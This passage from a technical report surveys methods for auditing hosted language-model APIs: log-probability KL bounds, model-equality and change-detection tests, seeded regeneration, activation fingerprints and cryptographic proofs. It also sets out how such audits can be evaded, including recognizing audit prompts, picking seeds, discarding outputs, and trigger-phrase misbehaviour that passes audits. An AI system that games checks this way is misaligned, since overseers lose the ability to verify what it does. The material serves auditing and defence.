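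*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven providers in March 2025. Four returned only text, two also returned the log-probability of each chosen token, and five returned the log-probabilities of the 5 or 20 most likely tokens at each position. Later that year, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) tested 710 endpoints on the gateway OpenRouter, where an endpoint is one model as served by one provider. Of these, 23% returned log-probabilities for the most likely tokens at each position.

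If the API returns only text, the operator is limited to the methods for samples. If it also returns the chosen tokens' log-probabilities, the operator can add them up to get ln Q(y). If the base is an open-weight model that the operator can run, subtracting ln P(y) then gives the k1 estimate, which is as good as the company's own. If the base is also behind an API, and that API scores only the base's own outputs, the operator can't get P(y) for texts from Q.

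### Bounds from a partial list

A list of the likeliest tokens allows the operator to replace part of the sampled log ratio with an exact sum. Let S be the tokens on Q's list at some position, and suppose the operator knows their probabilities under P too. Let q and p be the total probabilities that Q and P give to all other tokens. Lumping those tokens together as if they were one, as the training method ResOPD does, gives a lower bound on the KL of the step:

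KL ≥ Σ Q(v) ln [Q(v)/P(v)] + q ln(q/p)

where the sum is over the tokens v in S. By the chain rule, this bound falls short by exactly q times the KL between the two models' distributions over the unseen tokens. That KL can be enormous, because P may give almost no probability to an unseen token that Q sometimes picks.

An upper bound therefore needs a floor f, meaning that P gives every unseen token a probability of at least f. No unseen token can have a probability under Q above m, the smaller of q and the lowest probability on Q's list. Each unseen log ratio is then at most ln(m/f), so

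KL ≤ Σ Q(v) ln [Q(v)/P(v)] + q ln(m/f)

Suppose Q's list contains two tokens with probabilities 0.60 and 0.38, and the base gives them 0.70 and 0.28. Both models give the remaining 2% to other tokens. The lower bound on the KL is 0.024 nats. If the base mixes in a 1% uniform floor over 100,000 tokens, the minimum token probability f is one in ten million, and the upper bound is 0.268 nats. Over 1,000 such steps, the KL could be anywhere from 24 to 268 nats, and the whole gap comes from the unseen 2%.

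If both models are behind APIs, their lists may differ, but a token's absence from a list still limits how probable it can be. In the three-plan example from the first section, the base's two most likely plans are repair and replace, which total 99%, so the base bypasses the valve at most 1% of the time. The bypass-favouring process lists the bypass at 50%, so the operator gets the same lower bound of 1.61 nats as the first section's inspector. An operator who used only repair, the one plan on both lists, and grouped the rest together would get a lower bound of 0.08 nats.

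Some APIs used to let customers measure the tail as well. The logit bias parameter adds a chosen amount b to one token's score, which multiplies its odds by e^b. A large enough b brings an unlikely token into the list, and dividing its reported odds by e^b recovers the original odds. According to Cai and colleagues, several major providers removed or restricted this feature after researchers used it to reconstruct full distributions.

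### Hidden settings and hidden reasoning

All of this assumes that the company sampled from the probabilities it reports. Suppose it reports values at temperature 1 but samples at 0.5. If only two tokens are possible, a token listed at 10% will appear 1.2% of the time. The operator could detect this by sending the same prompt 1,000 times and finding the token in about 12 replies instead of 100. That check works for the first token, but most longer opening sequences recur too rarely for their frequencies to be measured.

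When a model's reasoning is hidden, the reported log-probabilities depend on text the operator can't see. They add up to the log-probability of the answer given that text. On average, this is higher than ln Q(y) by the mutual information between the reasoning and the answer, as the section on hidden steps explained. If the base answers directly, so that ln P(y) is exact, the estimated KL is therefore an upper bound in expectation. If the base hides its reasoning too, the estimate can be too high or too low. Some services show only a summary of the reasoning. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) proposes checking a model's identity from these summaries, with the help of a trusted auditor who holds secret verification material.

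### Testing whether the named model wrote the text

Many outsiders only want to know whether the outputs come from the model that the provider names. A provider can save money by serving a smaller model or by quantizing the model, which stores its weights in fewer bits. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined unofficial resellers and found one whose "GPT-5" had the fingerprint of GLM-4-9B, a much cheaper model. Asking the model what it is isn't enough to detect these substitutions. The models that Cai and colleagues questioned usually named their family and developer, but gave reliable answers about their size or quantization less than 5% of the time.

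A statistical test starts from the null hypothesis that the API and a trusted reference have the same output distribution. The auditor computes a statistic that tends to be larger when the distributions differ, and rejects the hypothesis if the statistic is above a threshold. The threshold is set so that, if the distributions are the same, the statistic exceeds it only, for example, 5% of the time.

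*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) used maximum mean discrepancy as the statistic, with a kernel that counts the positions at which two texts have the same token. The null hypothesis covers a fixed set of prompts, which in the main tests were 25 snippets of Wikipedia that the model had to continue for up to 50 tokens. With an average of ten continuations per prompt, the test had a median power (chance of detection) of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked versions of five models. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. Cai and colleagues also found a power below 20% for 8-bit versions of smaller models.

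In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models, with a 1% error rate. They counted both 32-bit and 16-bit weights as honest service. Eleven endpoints failed, and each audit cost less than a dollar. A failure shows that the text differs but doesn't identify the cause. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), Zhu, Ye and colleagues found that the same statistic rejected one provider's Mistral model every time because its API dropped the space at the start of each reply. The rejection rate fell to 21% once they put the space back.

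Their own test needs only one reply per prompt, but also a local copy of the genuine model:

1. Take 100 prompts from real conversations. Get one reply to each from the API and 100 from the local copy.
2. Score every reply by how far down the local model's ranking its tokens are, using the average logarithm of the rank.
3. Find the percentile of the API's score among the 100 local scores for the same prompt.
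4. Check whether the 100 percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be if the models are the same. The statistic, called Cramér–von Mises, adds up the squared gaps between the sorted percentiles and an even spacing.

Zhu and colleagues compared the two tests with 100 API replies each. They varied the share of requests that went to the altered model from none to all, and averaged the power over that range:

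| Hidden change | Rank test | Maximum mean discrepancy |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit Llama 3B | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| 4-bit Mistral 7B | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 4-bit Gemma 9B | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| 8-bit versions of the same three | 0.05–0.13 | 0.04–0.16 |
| Added jailbreak prompt (Mistral, Gemma) | 0.86–0.90 | 0.75–0.82 |

An API serving the advertised model would score about 0.05, so the rank test did no better than chance on 8-bit Gemma and Mistral. The test can also miss a substitute model because it pools the percentiles from all prompts. If a substitute scored in the lower half on half of the prompts and in the upper half on the rest, the pooled percentiles could still look evenly spread.

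When the substitute is an entirely different model, a much simpler test is enough. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, use five prompts that ask for a choice from a short list, such as a number or a colour, because the most common choices differ between models. They send each prompt 50 times, use a chi-squared test to compare the counts with 1,000 stored replies from the official API, and combine the five results with a formula. For the four models they studied at different sample sizes, more than 99.5% of decisions were correct, at a cost of 0.3 to 4.8 cents per audit. But small changes to the system prompt or sampling settings also caused rejections for some models. *CertClaim* (2026) raises this as a general objection to equality tests, since an honest provider that changes its deployment looks like one that has swapped the model.

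### Detecting a change

An auditor who wants to know whether an API has changed since last month can use the API's earlier replies as the reference. This also works for closed models, but it can't show that the API was serving the right model to begin with.

In log-probability tracking, an auditor sends the one-letter prompt "x" and requests a single token with its list of log-probabilities. These values fluctuate even if the model stays the same, because servers process requests in batches of varying size and on different hardware. The null hypothesis is therefore that the old and new samples come from the same distribution. The test statistic is the absolute difference between a token's mean log-probability in the old and new samples, averaged over all tokens on the lists. Shuffling the replies between the two samples shows how large the statistic gets by chance.

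Chauvin and colleagues tested this on 290 altered versions of five small models, some changed by only one step of fine-tuning. In the table, accuracy is the chance that a changed model gets a higher score than an unchanged one, so guessing gives 0.5. The costs are for hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices.

| Method | Accuracy | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.88 | $332 |
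| Model Equality Testing | 0.67 | $146 |

They also monitored 189 commercial endpoints for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. None of the providers they contacted confirmed a particular change, though one replied that it makes changes regularly.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for APIs that return only text. The method looks for prompts after which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely next token. If the tokens' scores differ by g, the leading one has probability 1/(1 + e^(−g/T)) at temperature T. Suppose an update moves g from 0 to 0.01. At temperature 1, the leading token's probability rises from 50% to 50.25%, which is too small a change to notice. At temperature 0.001, it rises to 99.995%.

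B3IT looks for prompts whose top tokens are tied by sending random short inputs three times each at temperature 0 and keeping those that get more than one answer. It found such prompts for 78% of 131 endpoints. The theoretical version of the test takes as its null hypothesis that the same set of tokens is tied before and after, and rejects it if any token appears in only one of the two samples. With only three new replies, this would give many false alarms, because two evenly tied tokens produce three identical replies a quarter of the time. The practical version uses five prompts, with 50 old replies and three new ones for each, and averages the total variation distance between the old and new frequencies across prompts.

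On a similar benchmark, B3IT reached an accuracy of 0.9 for $2.20 a year, while the best text-only alternative reached 0.88 for $67. In 23 days of monitoring 53 endpoints, B3IT found eight lasting changes, one of which matched a provider's public notice that it had redirected an old Mistral model to a new one. B3IT fails when an API hides the model's reasoning, because the auditor can't see the first token the model writes.

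### A detected change can be tiny

The most sensitive tests are the least informative about the size of a change. In the near-tie example, for the same update at the same position, the KL of the updated model from the old one is 0.69 nats at temperature 0.001 but about 0.00001 nats at temperature 1. A customer who samples at temperature 1 might never notice a change that B3IT detects with a few queries.

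Maximum mean discrepancy at least estimates a distance. Gao and colleagues found that one provider's Llama-3 8B was as far from the published weights (0.03) as Llama-3 8B is from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model. This suggests a substantial change, but the distance can't be converted into a KL divergence in nats. Their kernel compares outputs position by position, so it gives a distance of zero in the earlier two-valve example if a plan consists only of the inlet and drain settings. The KL there is infinite because the base and the process never produce the same plan.

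### What a passed test rules out

An audit that finds no difference is evidence only against differences it would probably have found. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, 8-bit Gemma passed the rank test about as often as the genuine model would, so a pass doesn't help determine whether a provider uses it. No number of samples would let the kernel test distinguish the two valves. An auditor therefore needs to state which substitutions the test could detect, and with what power, before anyone can interpret a pass.

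Suppose a company sends a random 1% of requests to another model. If every reply from that model is recognizable, an auditor needs only one to detect the substitution. The chance that n queries produce none is 0.99^n, which falls below 5% at 299 queries and below 1% at 459. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) shows more generally that if a share ε of requests goes to the substitute and a fraction q of its replies are recognizable, then ln(1/δ)/(εq) queries miss the substitution with probability at most δ. If only half of the substitute's replies are recognizable, keeping the chance of a miss below 5% takes about 600 queries instead of 299.

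However, the genuine model must almost never produce a recognizable reply. Keeping the chance of a false alarm below 1% over 300 queries requires a rate of at most one in 30,000 replies. Confirming that rate with 95% confidence takes about 90,000 replies from the reference, none of them recognizable.

If the two models' replies overlap heavily, the auditor has to detect a small shift in frequencies instead, and the number of queries grows as 1/ε². For a 5% false-alarm rate and 95% power, it is roughly

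10.8 / (ε² χ²)

where χ² is the chi-square divergence of the substitute from the genuine model. Suppose the genuine model answers a question with "7" half the time and the substitute does so 70% of the time. Then χ² is 0.16, and detecting a 1% share takes about 680,000 queries. If the company sent every request to the substitute, about 68 would do.

Pairs of real models often fall in the easier case. Zhang and colleagues ask for random numbers or strings, which different models produce with different biases. For pairs of commercial models that the probe could separate well, detecting a 5% share typically took about 64 queries, and detecting a 40% share took 8. If that trend continued, a 1% share would take about 320. They can also estimate the share to within about 4 percentage points when the substitute is in their library, which is not accurate enough to measure a 1% share. The method could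 not reliably separate 54 of their 272 pairs because the models were too alike.

Passing such a test does not put an upper limit on the KL either, because an audit can miss the rerouted replies, just as a sample could miss the memorized plan in the section on certificates. If the other model's plans are 1,000 nats from the base, sending 1% of requests to that model moves the whole service about 10 nats, yet an audit of 100 queries has a 37% chance of containing no rerouted reply. The null hypothesis also covers only the prompts in the test, so a model that misbehaves only when a prompt contains a certain phrase can pass any number of audits that never use that phrase.

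### Repeated audits

False alarms add up when an auditor repeats a test. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, avoid this by accumulating evidence with e-values, which work like the betting stake in the section on certificates. Every round, their system sends 800 short requests, turns the replies into embeddings and compares them with a baseline. It declares a change only when the combined evidence passes a threshold.

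In controlled trials, the system detected a new model version, 8-bit quantization and different server software in the first round after the change. A drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 rounds to detect, because each round added only a little evidence. The auditor can't treat the rounds as independent when combining them, because they all use the same baseline. If that baseline is unrepresentative by chance, every later round looks suspicious.

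The choice of baseline also determines which changes an auditor can detect. Chauvin and colleagues monitored commercial endpoints by comparing each day's log-probabilities with the previous day's, which catches sudden changes but can miss a slow drift. A fixed baseline catches both, but many of the changes it catches may be harmless. For example, when Leshin and colleagues detected a change at one provider, the company confirmed that it had moved to other hardware after a machine failed.

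### Audit prompts and ordinary traffic

The cheapest tests use prompts that few customers would send, such as a single letter or a request for random numbers. These tests can detect small changes, but they show only how the service responds to those prompts. A provider might also recognize the prompts and treat them differently, for instance by sending them to the genuine model. Cai and colleagues raise the same concern about well-known benchmark questions. Miao and colleagues therefore warn that their estimated substitution rate applies to the audited requests and may differ for ordinary ones.

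A change to an API can also block a test. In September 2025, Chauvin and colleagues found that OpenAI had begun to require at least 16 output tokens for its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which ruled out their one-token requests there.

Zhu and colleagues use prompts from real conversations partly to make audits harder to recognize, though they have not tested their method against a provider that knows exactly how it works. Their test needs only one reply per prompt, so an auditor could also apply it to replies that customers have already received. Customers would save their prompts and replies, and the auditor would later choose some at random, so the provider could not know which requests would be audited when it served them. This works only for open-weight models with known decoding settings, because the auditor still has to generate the 100 comparison replies.

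## Can an output be checked by generating it again?

The tests in the previous section compare frequencies, so they need many replies. A verifier who has the model's weights can check a single reply by running the model again on the same prompt. Sampling normally produces a different text each time, but a computer's random numbers are all computed from one starting number, the seed. With the same weights, prompt, settings and seed, the model should generate the same text.

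### How a seed fixes each token

Suppose again that each maintenance plan is a single token, with probabilities of 0.50 for repair, 0.49 for replace and 0.01 for bypass. The simplest sampling method, inverse cumulative probability, lays the options end to end on a line from 0 to 1. Repair covers 0 to 0.50, replace 0.50 to 0.99, and bypass 0.99 to 1. The seed determines a number u, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the program returns the option whose interval contains u. If u is 0.73, the plan is to replace the pump.

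According to Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, most modern inference software uses the Gumbel-max method instead, because it runs faster on GPUs. The program adds random noise to each token's score and picks the highest total:

token = argmax over i of (ℓᵢ + T gᵢ), with gᵢ = −ln(−ln uᵢ)

Here ℓᵢ is the model's logit (raw score) for token i, T is the temperature, and the seed determines a separate uᵢ for each token. At temperature 1, log probabilities can replace the logits because the two differ by the same constant for every token.

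| | Log probability | u from the seed | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | −0.69 | 0.30 | −0.19 | −0.88 |
| Replace | −0.71 | 0.60 | 0.67 | −0.04 |
| Bypass | −4.61 | 0.80 | 1.50 | −3.11 |

Over many seeds, sampling selects each option in proportion to its probability. The two sampling methods can turn the same seed into different tokens, so the verifier has to know which one the provider used.

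Checking a reply is faster than generating it because the verifier already has the whole text. It can feed the prompt and reply to the model together, compute the scores at every position in one parallel pass (called prefill), and check each choice. Karvonen and colleagues cite a speed advantage of three to five times, while Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *VeriLLM*, put the verification overhead at about 1% of the original generation.

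### Why a rerun can give a different text

Computers store a limited number of digits and round after every addition, so the order in which numbers are added can change the result. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 is 100, because rounding removes each 0.4, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) is 101.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He, September 2025) attributes the differences between reruns to changes in the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together. People often blamed parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order, but the paper points out that a GPU can repeat the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times and produce identical bits every time. GPU software picks the fastest way to split up a sum for each batch size. For example, *Detent* (2026) notes that FlashAttention-3, a widely used program for one part of the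 calculation, sets its number of splits from the batch. A customer's text can therefore depend on how busy the server is. In the Thinking Machines experiment, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters received the same prompt 1,000 times and produced 80 different texts, even though it always took the most likely token.

Rounding changes a token only when two candidates are almost tied. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, measured how often this happens when a model always takes the most likely token. The top two tokens were within 0.1 nats of each other at about 1% of positions. Moving to another type of GPU shifted the gap between them by a median of 0.063 nats in BF16, a common 16-bit number format. If gaps below 0.1 nats are evenly spread, a shift of that size will change about 0.3% of tokens, and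 96% of 1,000-token texts will contain at least one change. In the experiments, at least two of the three GPU types produced different texts for 31% to 100% of problems, depending on the model and test.

Once one token differs, the two runs are continuing different texts. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found that hundreds of tokens often matched before the first difference, but almost none matched after it. This is another reason for the verifier to feed in the provider's own tokens and check them one at a time.

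### Making inference repeatable

One remedy is to use batch-invariant kernels, GPU programs that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, puts the throughput loss from the Thinking Machines version at about 20%. Gond and colleagues measured larger slowdowns. The matrix multiplication kernel's peak speed was 63% lower than the standard kernel's, and the deterministic mode of SGLang, an inference program, was 24% to 36% slower overall. When only one request in a batch of 11 needed a repeatable answer, all 11 had to use the slow kernels, and throughput fell from 931 to 415 tokens a second.

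LLM-42, which Gond and colleagues released in January 2026, sustained 911 tokens a second in the same test. It generates tokens with the fast kernels, then replays them in windows of a fixed size, so that the additions in the replay always happen in the same order. It keeps the tokens up to the first mismatch, takes the replay's token at that point, and continues from there. Even when every request needed a repeatable answer, it recomputed at most 11% of tokens.

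The overhead of making outputs reproducible may matter less in future. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports batch-invariant kernels with negligible overhead when generating text. *CoRun* (2026) pads batches to fixed shapes. In its test, 32 prompts produced the same tokens when run alone as in a batch of 32, but the replies were at most 8 tokens long.

Exact regeneration is harder across different GPU types. Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026), in *EigenAI*, fix the GPU type, drivers and software and record the seed in a signed receipt. All 10,000 test runs on H100 GPUs matched exactly, with about 1.8% added delay, but none matched between an A100 and an H100. *BlockLock* (2026) likewise treats each GPU architecture as a separate deployment with its own guarantee. Cooper and colleagues avoided the specialized circuits that differ between GPU generations and got identical bits on A100, L40S and H100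 GPUs for the linear layers, which do most of the arithmetic. The attention layers still differed on the H100, which changed one token out of 381,426 on a mathematics test.

A deterministic mode can also fail when the provider generates a text token by token and the verifier processes it in one pass, which is the case that matters for verification. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared the scores from these two methods, using the deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM with two attention programs each. For Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four combinations matched at all 384 positions, but the fourth matched at only 3. For Gemma 3 4B, no combination matched at more than 192. Most of these mismatches would be too small to change a token, but they rule out a check that requires identical bits. The paper's own system, also called Vosti, matched in every test and has a computer-checked proof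 that it will always match on a fixed setup, though it runs more slowly than the standard modes.

Cankaya instead leaves the provider's software unchanged. If the provider records the GPU type, weights, software versions, division of work between GPUs and batch size at every step, a verifier can reproduce the rounding exactly. In Cankaya's experiments, the number of other requests in the batch mattered, but their content did not. The exception was some software for compressed models that adds numbers in whatever order they arrive. Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the rounding of four NVIDIA GPU types on an ordinary processor, so the verifier may not need the same GPUs.

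### Allowing for the noise

If exact repetition is impractical, the verifier can measure how far each token is from the one it would have chosen. Token-DiFR, the method of Karvonen and colleagues, uses the same seed as the provider to compute the Gumbel noise. If the provider returned token t and the verifier's own choice is v, the score is:

δ = (ℓᵥ + T gᵥ) − (ℓₜ + T gₜ)

The score is zero if the tokens agree. In the table of three plans, a provider that returned repair instead of replace would score −0.04 + 0.88 = 0.84, and one that returned bypass would score 3.07. Rounding noise typically produces much smaller scores. If the verifier's top-k or top-p setting excludes the provider's token, the score is infinite, so the method caps all scores. It then averages them over many tokens and compares the result with the average from honest runs.

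The check needs many tokens because most of them match even when something is wrong. A 4-bit version of Qwen3-30B-A3B still produced the verifier's token 93% of the time, and a run with the wrong seed did so 85% of the time, since the model often gives one token nearly all the probability. The table gives the AUC, the chance that an altered batch of tokens scores higher than an honest one (0.5 is no better than guessing). The honest runs came from more than one GPU type.

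| Change to Qwen3-30B-A3B | 100 tokens | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 0.9999 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 4-bit weights | 0.978 | 0.9993 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 8-bit cache of earlier tokens | 0.832 | 0.922 | 0.979 | 1.000 |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.528 | 0.556 | 0.624 | 0.769 |

When Karvonen and colleagues counted only performance at false-alarm rates below 1%, the figure for 4-bit weights at 300 tokens fell to 0.977.

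Checking with the seed makes cheating harder. A simpler check uses the average log probability of the provider's tokens and needs no seed, but a provider can defeat it by running a 4-bit model at a slightly lower temperature, which brings the average back to what an honest provider would produce. Token-DiFR, which uses the seed, still detected the change.

The method's clearest failure is in the temperature row. With false alarms limited to 1%, the test did no better than guessing even with 10,000 tokens, though it needed only a few thousand when the provider and verifier used the same hardware and software. Qwen3-30B-A3B behaved so differently under another inference program, Hugging Face Transformers, that honest runs looked like runs with an 8-bit cache. So the verifier has to decide which differences count as honest. Karvonen and colleagues did not test speculative decoding, in which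 a small model drafts tokens for the large one to accept or reject. To check such outputs, a verifier would also need a record of which tokens the large model had accepted.

Sampling at temperature 0 involves no randomness, so anyone with the weights can run the check without a seed. Karvonen and colleagues ran this check on five companies that serve Llama 3.1 8B. Three had high scores, but two of those used an older prompt format, which probably explains much of the difference. A dishonest company could evade the check by serving the right model only at temperature 0.

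An average score can easily miss one altered decision. If a company changes only the token that decides between repairing the pump and bypassing the valve, and each token's score is capped at 5, the average over 10,000 tokens rises by at most 0.0005. Rejecting every text that contains a high-scoring token would also reject many honest texts. In honest runs of Llama 3.1 8B, about 4 tokens in 10,000 fell outside the set the verifier allowed, enough to affect about a third of 1,000-token texts. By contrast, when an output can be repeated exactly, a single mismatch shows that something changed.

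### Fingerprints of the model's activations

A provider can also send a record of the model's activations, the intermediate numbers that a network computes for each token. These change a little even when the final token does not. The TOPLOC method records the 128 largest activations in the last hidden layer once every 32 tokens and compresses them into 258 bytes. The verifier runs the text through the model and compares its own activations with the record. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) used TOPLOC to check texts that untrusted computers generated for training a model, and reports that checking was up to 100 times faster than generating.

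In Activation-DiFR, also by Karvonen and colleagues, the provider multiplies the activations by a random matrix that the verifier also knows, then sends the few resulting numbers. The method detected 4-bit weights from two tokens with an AUC of 0.9997. When the provider and verifier had different GPUs, it needed 7.25 bytes per token to detect the 8-bit cache with an AUC of 0.999, while TOPLOC needed 32.

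But fingerprints don't check the sampling. A provider can write any text it likes, run the correct model over it and submit fingerprints that pass the check. Because it would still have to pay to run the correct model, the method works against a provider that wants to save money with a cheaper one, but it doesn't stop a provider from choosing what the text says.

### Rechecking a random share

Rechecking a random sample of records can be enough. Cankaya calculates that 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of exposing a company that falsifies 0.1% of its records, however many records it has, if every check of a false record detects it.

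With penalties, checking an even smaller share of answers can be enough. *Proof of Sampling* (Zhang and Wang, 2024) considers a network in which a server earns a reward R for each answer, and honest computation costs C. With probability p, a second server repeats the computation with the same seed, and if the answers differ, the cheating server pays a penalty S. A fraction r of the servers may collude with the first one.

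1. An honest server earns R − C.
2. A server that skips the computation is caught with probability p(1 − r). It then loses the reward and pays the penalty, so on average it earns R − p(1 − r)(R + S).
3. Honesty pays better if p > C / [(1 − r)(R + S)].

Suppose an answer costs 1 cent to compute and earns 1.2 cents, the penalty for cheating is $1, and 10% of servers collude. Rechecking 1.1% of answers is enough to make cheating unprofitable. With a penalty of 10 cents, the share rises to 9.9%. These figures assume that a recheck always exposes a cheat. If a recheck caught only half of cheats, as might happen with short texts and a noise-tolerant test, the shares would double.

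The calculation also assumes that the company cheats only to save computing costs. Alves and colleagues give a more general condition. If cheating brings a gain G when nobody checks and a penalty S when caught, it is unprofitable once the share of outputs checked exceeds G/(G + S). If a manipulated maintenance plan is worth $10,000 to the company and the penalty is $1, the regulator would have to check 99.99% of plans. With a penalty of $1 million, checking 1% is enough. The penalty therefore has to reflect what the company could gain from a false output, which may be far more than the cost of computing an honest one.

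Verifiers may cheat too. Because most answers are honest, a verifier can collect its fee by approving everything without checking. Wang and colleagues require verifiers to submit randomly chosen activations with their verdicts, and to commit to these values before seeing anyone else's. The network sends checking jobs in the same form as ordinary requests, so a server can't tell which it has received. Their guarantee holds only if most verifiers in the network are honest. If dishonest verifiers dominate the small group handling a case, either side can appeal once to a new random group.

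### What a match leaves open

An exact match shows that the named model, given this prompt, these settings and this seed, produces this text. The verifier also computes the text's probability itself, which removes the risk of a company reporting the wrong densities (see the section on certificates). But a match doesn't show that the text is a random sample from the model.

The company may have chosen the seed to get a particular output. To get a bypass from the three-plan model by inverse cumulative probability, it can compute the three probabilities once and then try seeds until u is above 0.99. This takes about 100 tries on average and no further runs of the model. Each seed tried counts as a draw, as described in the section on selection, so n seeds allow a max-divergence of up to ln n. A billion seeds, which a computer can try in minutes, allow 20.7 nats. The same method works in principle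 for any text, but a 2,000-token plan with a probability of e^(−2,000) would take far too many tries. To prevent the company from selecting seeds, someone else has to control them. The next section discusses how, along with proofs that don't require the verifier to hold the weights.

The company may also have discarded other outputs. If it generates 64 plans with 64 properly random seeds and delivers the one it likes best, that plan passes every check in this section. Rounding errors can provide some evidence of this, because with ordinary kernels they depend on the batch size. If the company generated the 64 plans in one batch but reported a batch of one, the verifier's numbers would probably not match the company's. Cankaya suggests that regulators might require ordinary kernels because batch-invariant ones hide the batch size. But some neighbouring batch sizes gave identical results in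 Cankaya's tests, and plans generated one at a time or on another server would not affect the rounding errors in the delivered plan.

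## Can a cryptographic proof show that an output was drawn as claimed?

Rerunning a model requires its weights, which many companies keep secret, and a match doesn't show that the seed was random. A cryptographic proof can replace the rerun, and a seed from outside the company can replace one that the company picked. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, gives the claim to prove as

y = F(W, x, r)

where x is the prompt, y is the output, W is the set of weights to which the company committed in advance, and r is a seed that it could not choose. F is the exact rule for turning these into text, including how to sample each token and when to stop. Without the stopping rule, every beginning of a valid reply would also be valid, and a company could cut off a maintenance plan just before the step that reopens a valve.

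### How a company commits to weights and proves a calculation

A commitment relies on a hash function, which turns any data into a short fingerprint in such a way that nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same fingerprint. A common method is a hash tree:

1. The company splits the weights into blocks and hashes each block.
2. It hashes neighbouring hashes together in pairs, and repeats this until one hash is left.
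3. It publishes that last hash before it serves any requests.

Changing a single weight changes the published hash. If the weights are split into a million blocks, the company can later show that a particular block belongs to the commitment by revealing that block and 20 other hashes.

Anyone can recompute the hash for an open-weight model, but for a closed model the hash shows only that the company keeps using the same weights. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, note that a commitment doesn't establish that the weights belong to the model the company advertises. If a company commits to a tuned model and calls it the base, every later proof will be valid, but the divergence limit will apply to distance from the tuned model instead of the real base.

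Proving that the committed weights produced an output takes four more steps:

1. The company writes the model's calculation as equations between whole numbers, with lookup tables for functions such as the exponential.
2. It runs the model and commits to the intermediate values.
3. Random numbers, called challenges, determine how to combine the equations into a few tests.
4. The company reveals the few values that the tests need, and the verifier checks them against the commitments.

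A few random tests are enough because a wrong calculation fails almost all of them. Suppose a company claims that multiplying the matrices W and X gives Y. In a method called Freivalds' check, the verifier draws a random vector v and checks that Yv equals W(Xv), which takes much less work than multiplying the matrices. If one entry of Y is wrong, the check passes only if the matching entry of v is zero. The chance of that is about one in two billion when the entries of v come from about two billion possible values, as they would in the number system that Sable uses. Freivalds' check requires access to W, but proof systems apply the same principle to committed values.

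The company must not be able to predict the challenges when it makes its commitments. To avoid a live exchange with a verifier, most systems compute the challenges by hashing the commitments, so that changing a commitment changes the challenges. A dishonest company can still try many sets of commitments, so each try must have a tiny chance of success. For Sable that chance is about 2^(−103), so even after 2^64 tries the company's overall chance would be about two in a trillion.

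A zero-knowledge proof also hides the weights by mixing random masks into the values it reveals. Sable's proofs lack these masks. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 Sable proofs would reveal enough to reconstruct every weight, so Sable suits only open-weight models.

### Where the seed comes from

The simplest source of randomness for the seed is a nonce, a random 256-bit number that the customer supplies. Sable computes the seed by hashing the nonce together with the weight commitment, the prompt and the sampling settings. A customer who picks the nonce at random knows that the company didn't choose the seed. A regulator who reads the record later can't be sure of this, because the company could have posed as the customer and tried nonces until one produced the plan it wanted.

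A public beacon publishes a new random value at regular intervals, which everyone can use and check. Relying on one assumes that its operators neither leak values early nor steer them. *Verifiable Random Sampling* (Yeoh, Rethinasamy and colleagues, 2026) points out that if all the operators are corrupt, users can't tell whether a value is fresh. The company also has to register each request before the beacon publishes the value for it. If it can pick among past values, or register several versions of a request and keep one, it can still choose its seed.

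With a verifiable random function, the company computes the seed from the request and a secret key, and proves it used the key correctly. Each request has exactly one valid seed. But the company can compute the seed for any request in advance, so the method assumes the company has no influence over the requests. If a friendly customer will send any of 1,000 harmless rewordings, the company can pick the rewording whose seed suits it best.

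Yeoh and colleagues published a protocol in July 2026 that aims to produce numbers nobody could have known in advance:

1. The hash of the latest block on a blockchain determines a set of random quantum circuits.
2. A provider runs the circuits on a quantum computer and posts the measured results to the blockchain before a deadline.
3. The verifier calculates how probable each result was, multiplies it by the number of possible results, averages these products and subtracts 1. An ideal quantum computer scores about 1 because it produces likely results more often, while a classical computer that guesses scores about 0.
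4. If the score is high enough, the results must contain real randomness. The verifier combines them with a second, independent source to get an almost uniform random number.

The protocol assumes that no ordinary computer can simulate the circuits before the deadline, that block hashes are hard enough to predict, and that the second source stays secret until the provider has posted its results. Checking the score takes a lot of computation, because the verifier has to calculate the probabilities on ordinary computers. Someone could also start several runs in parallel and keep the best one, so the verifier always takes the first record after a time fixed in advance.

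A customer who only wants to check the company's replies can use a nonce and doesn't need a quantum computer. The other sources are useful when a third party has to trust the seed.

### Seed retries and refusals

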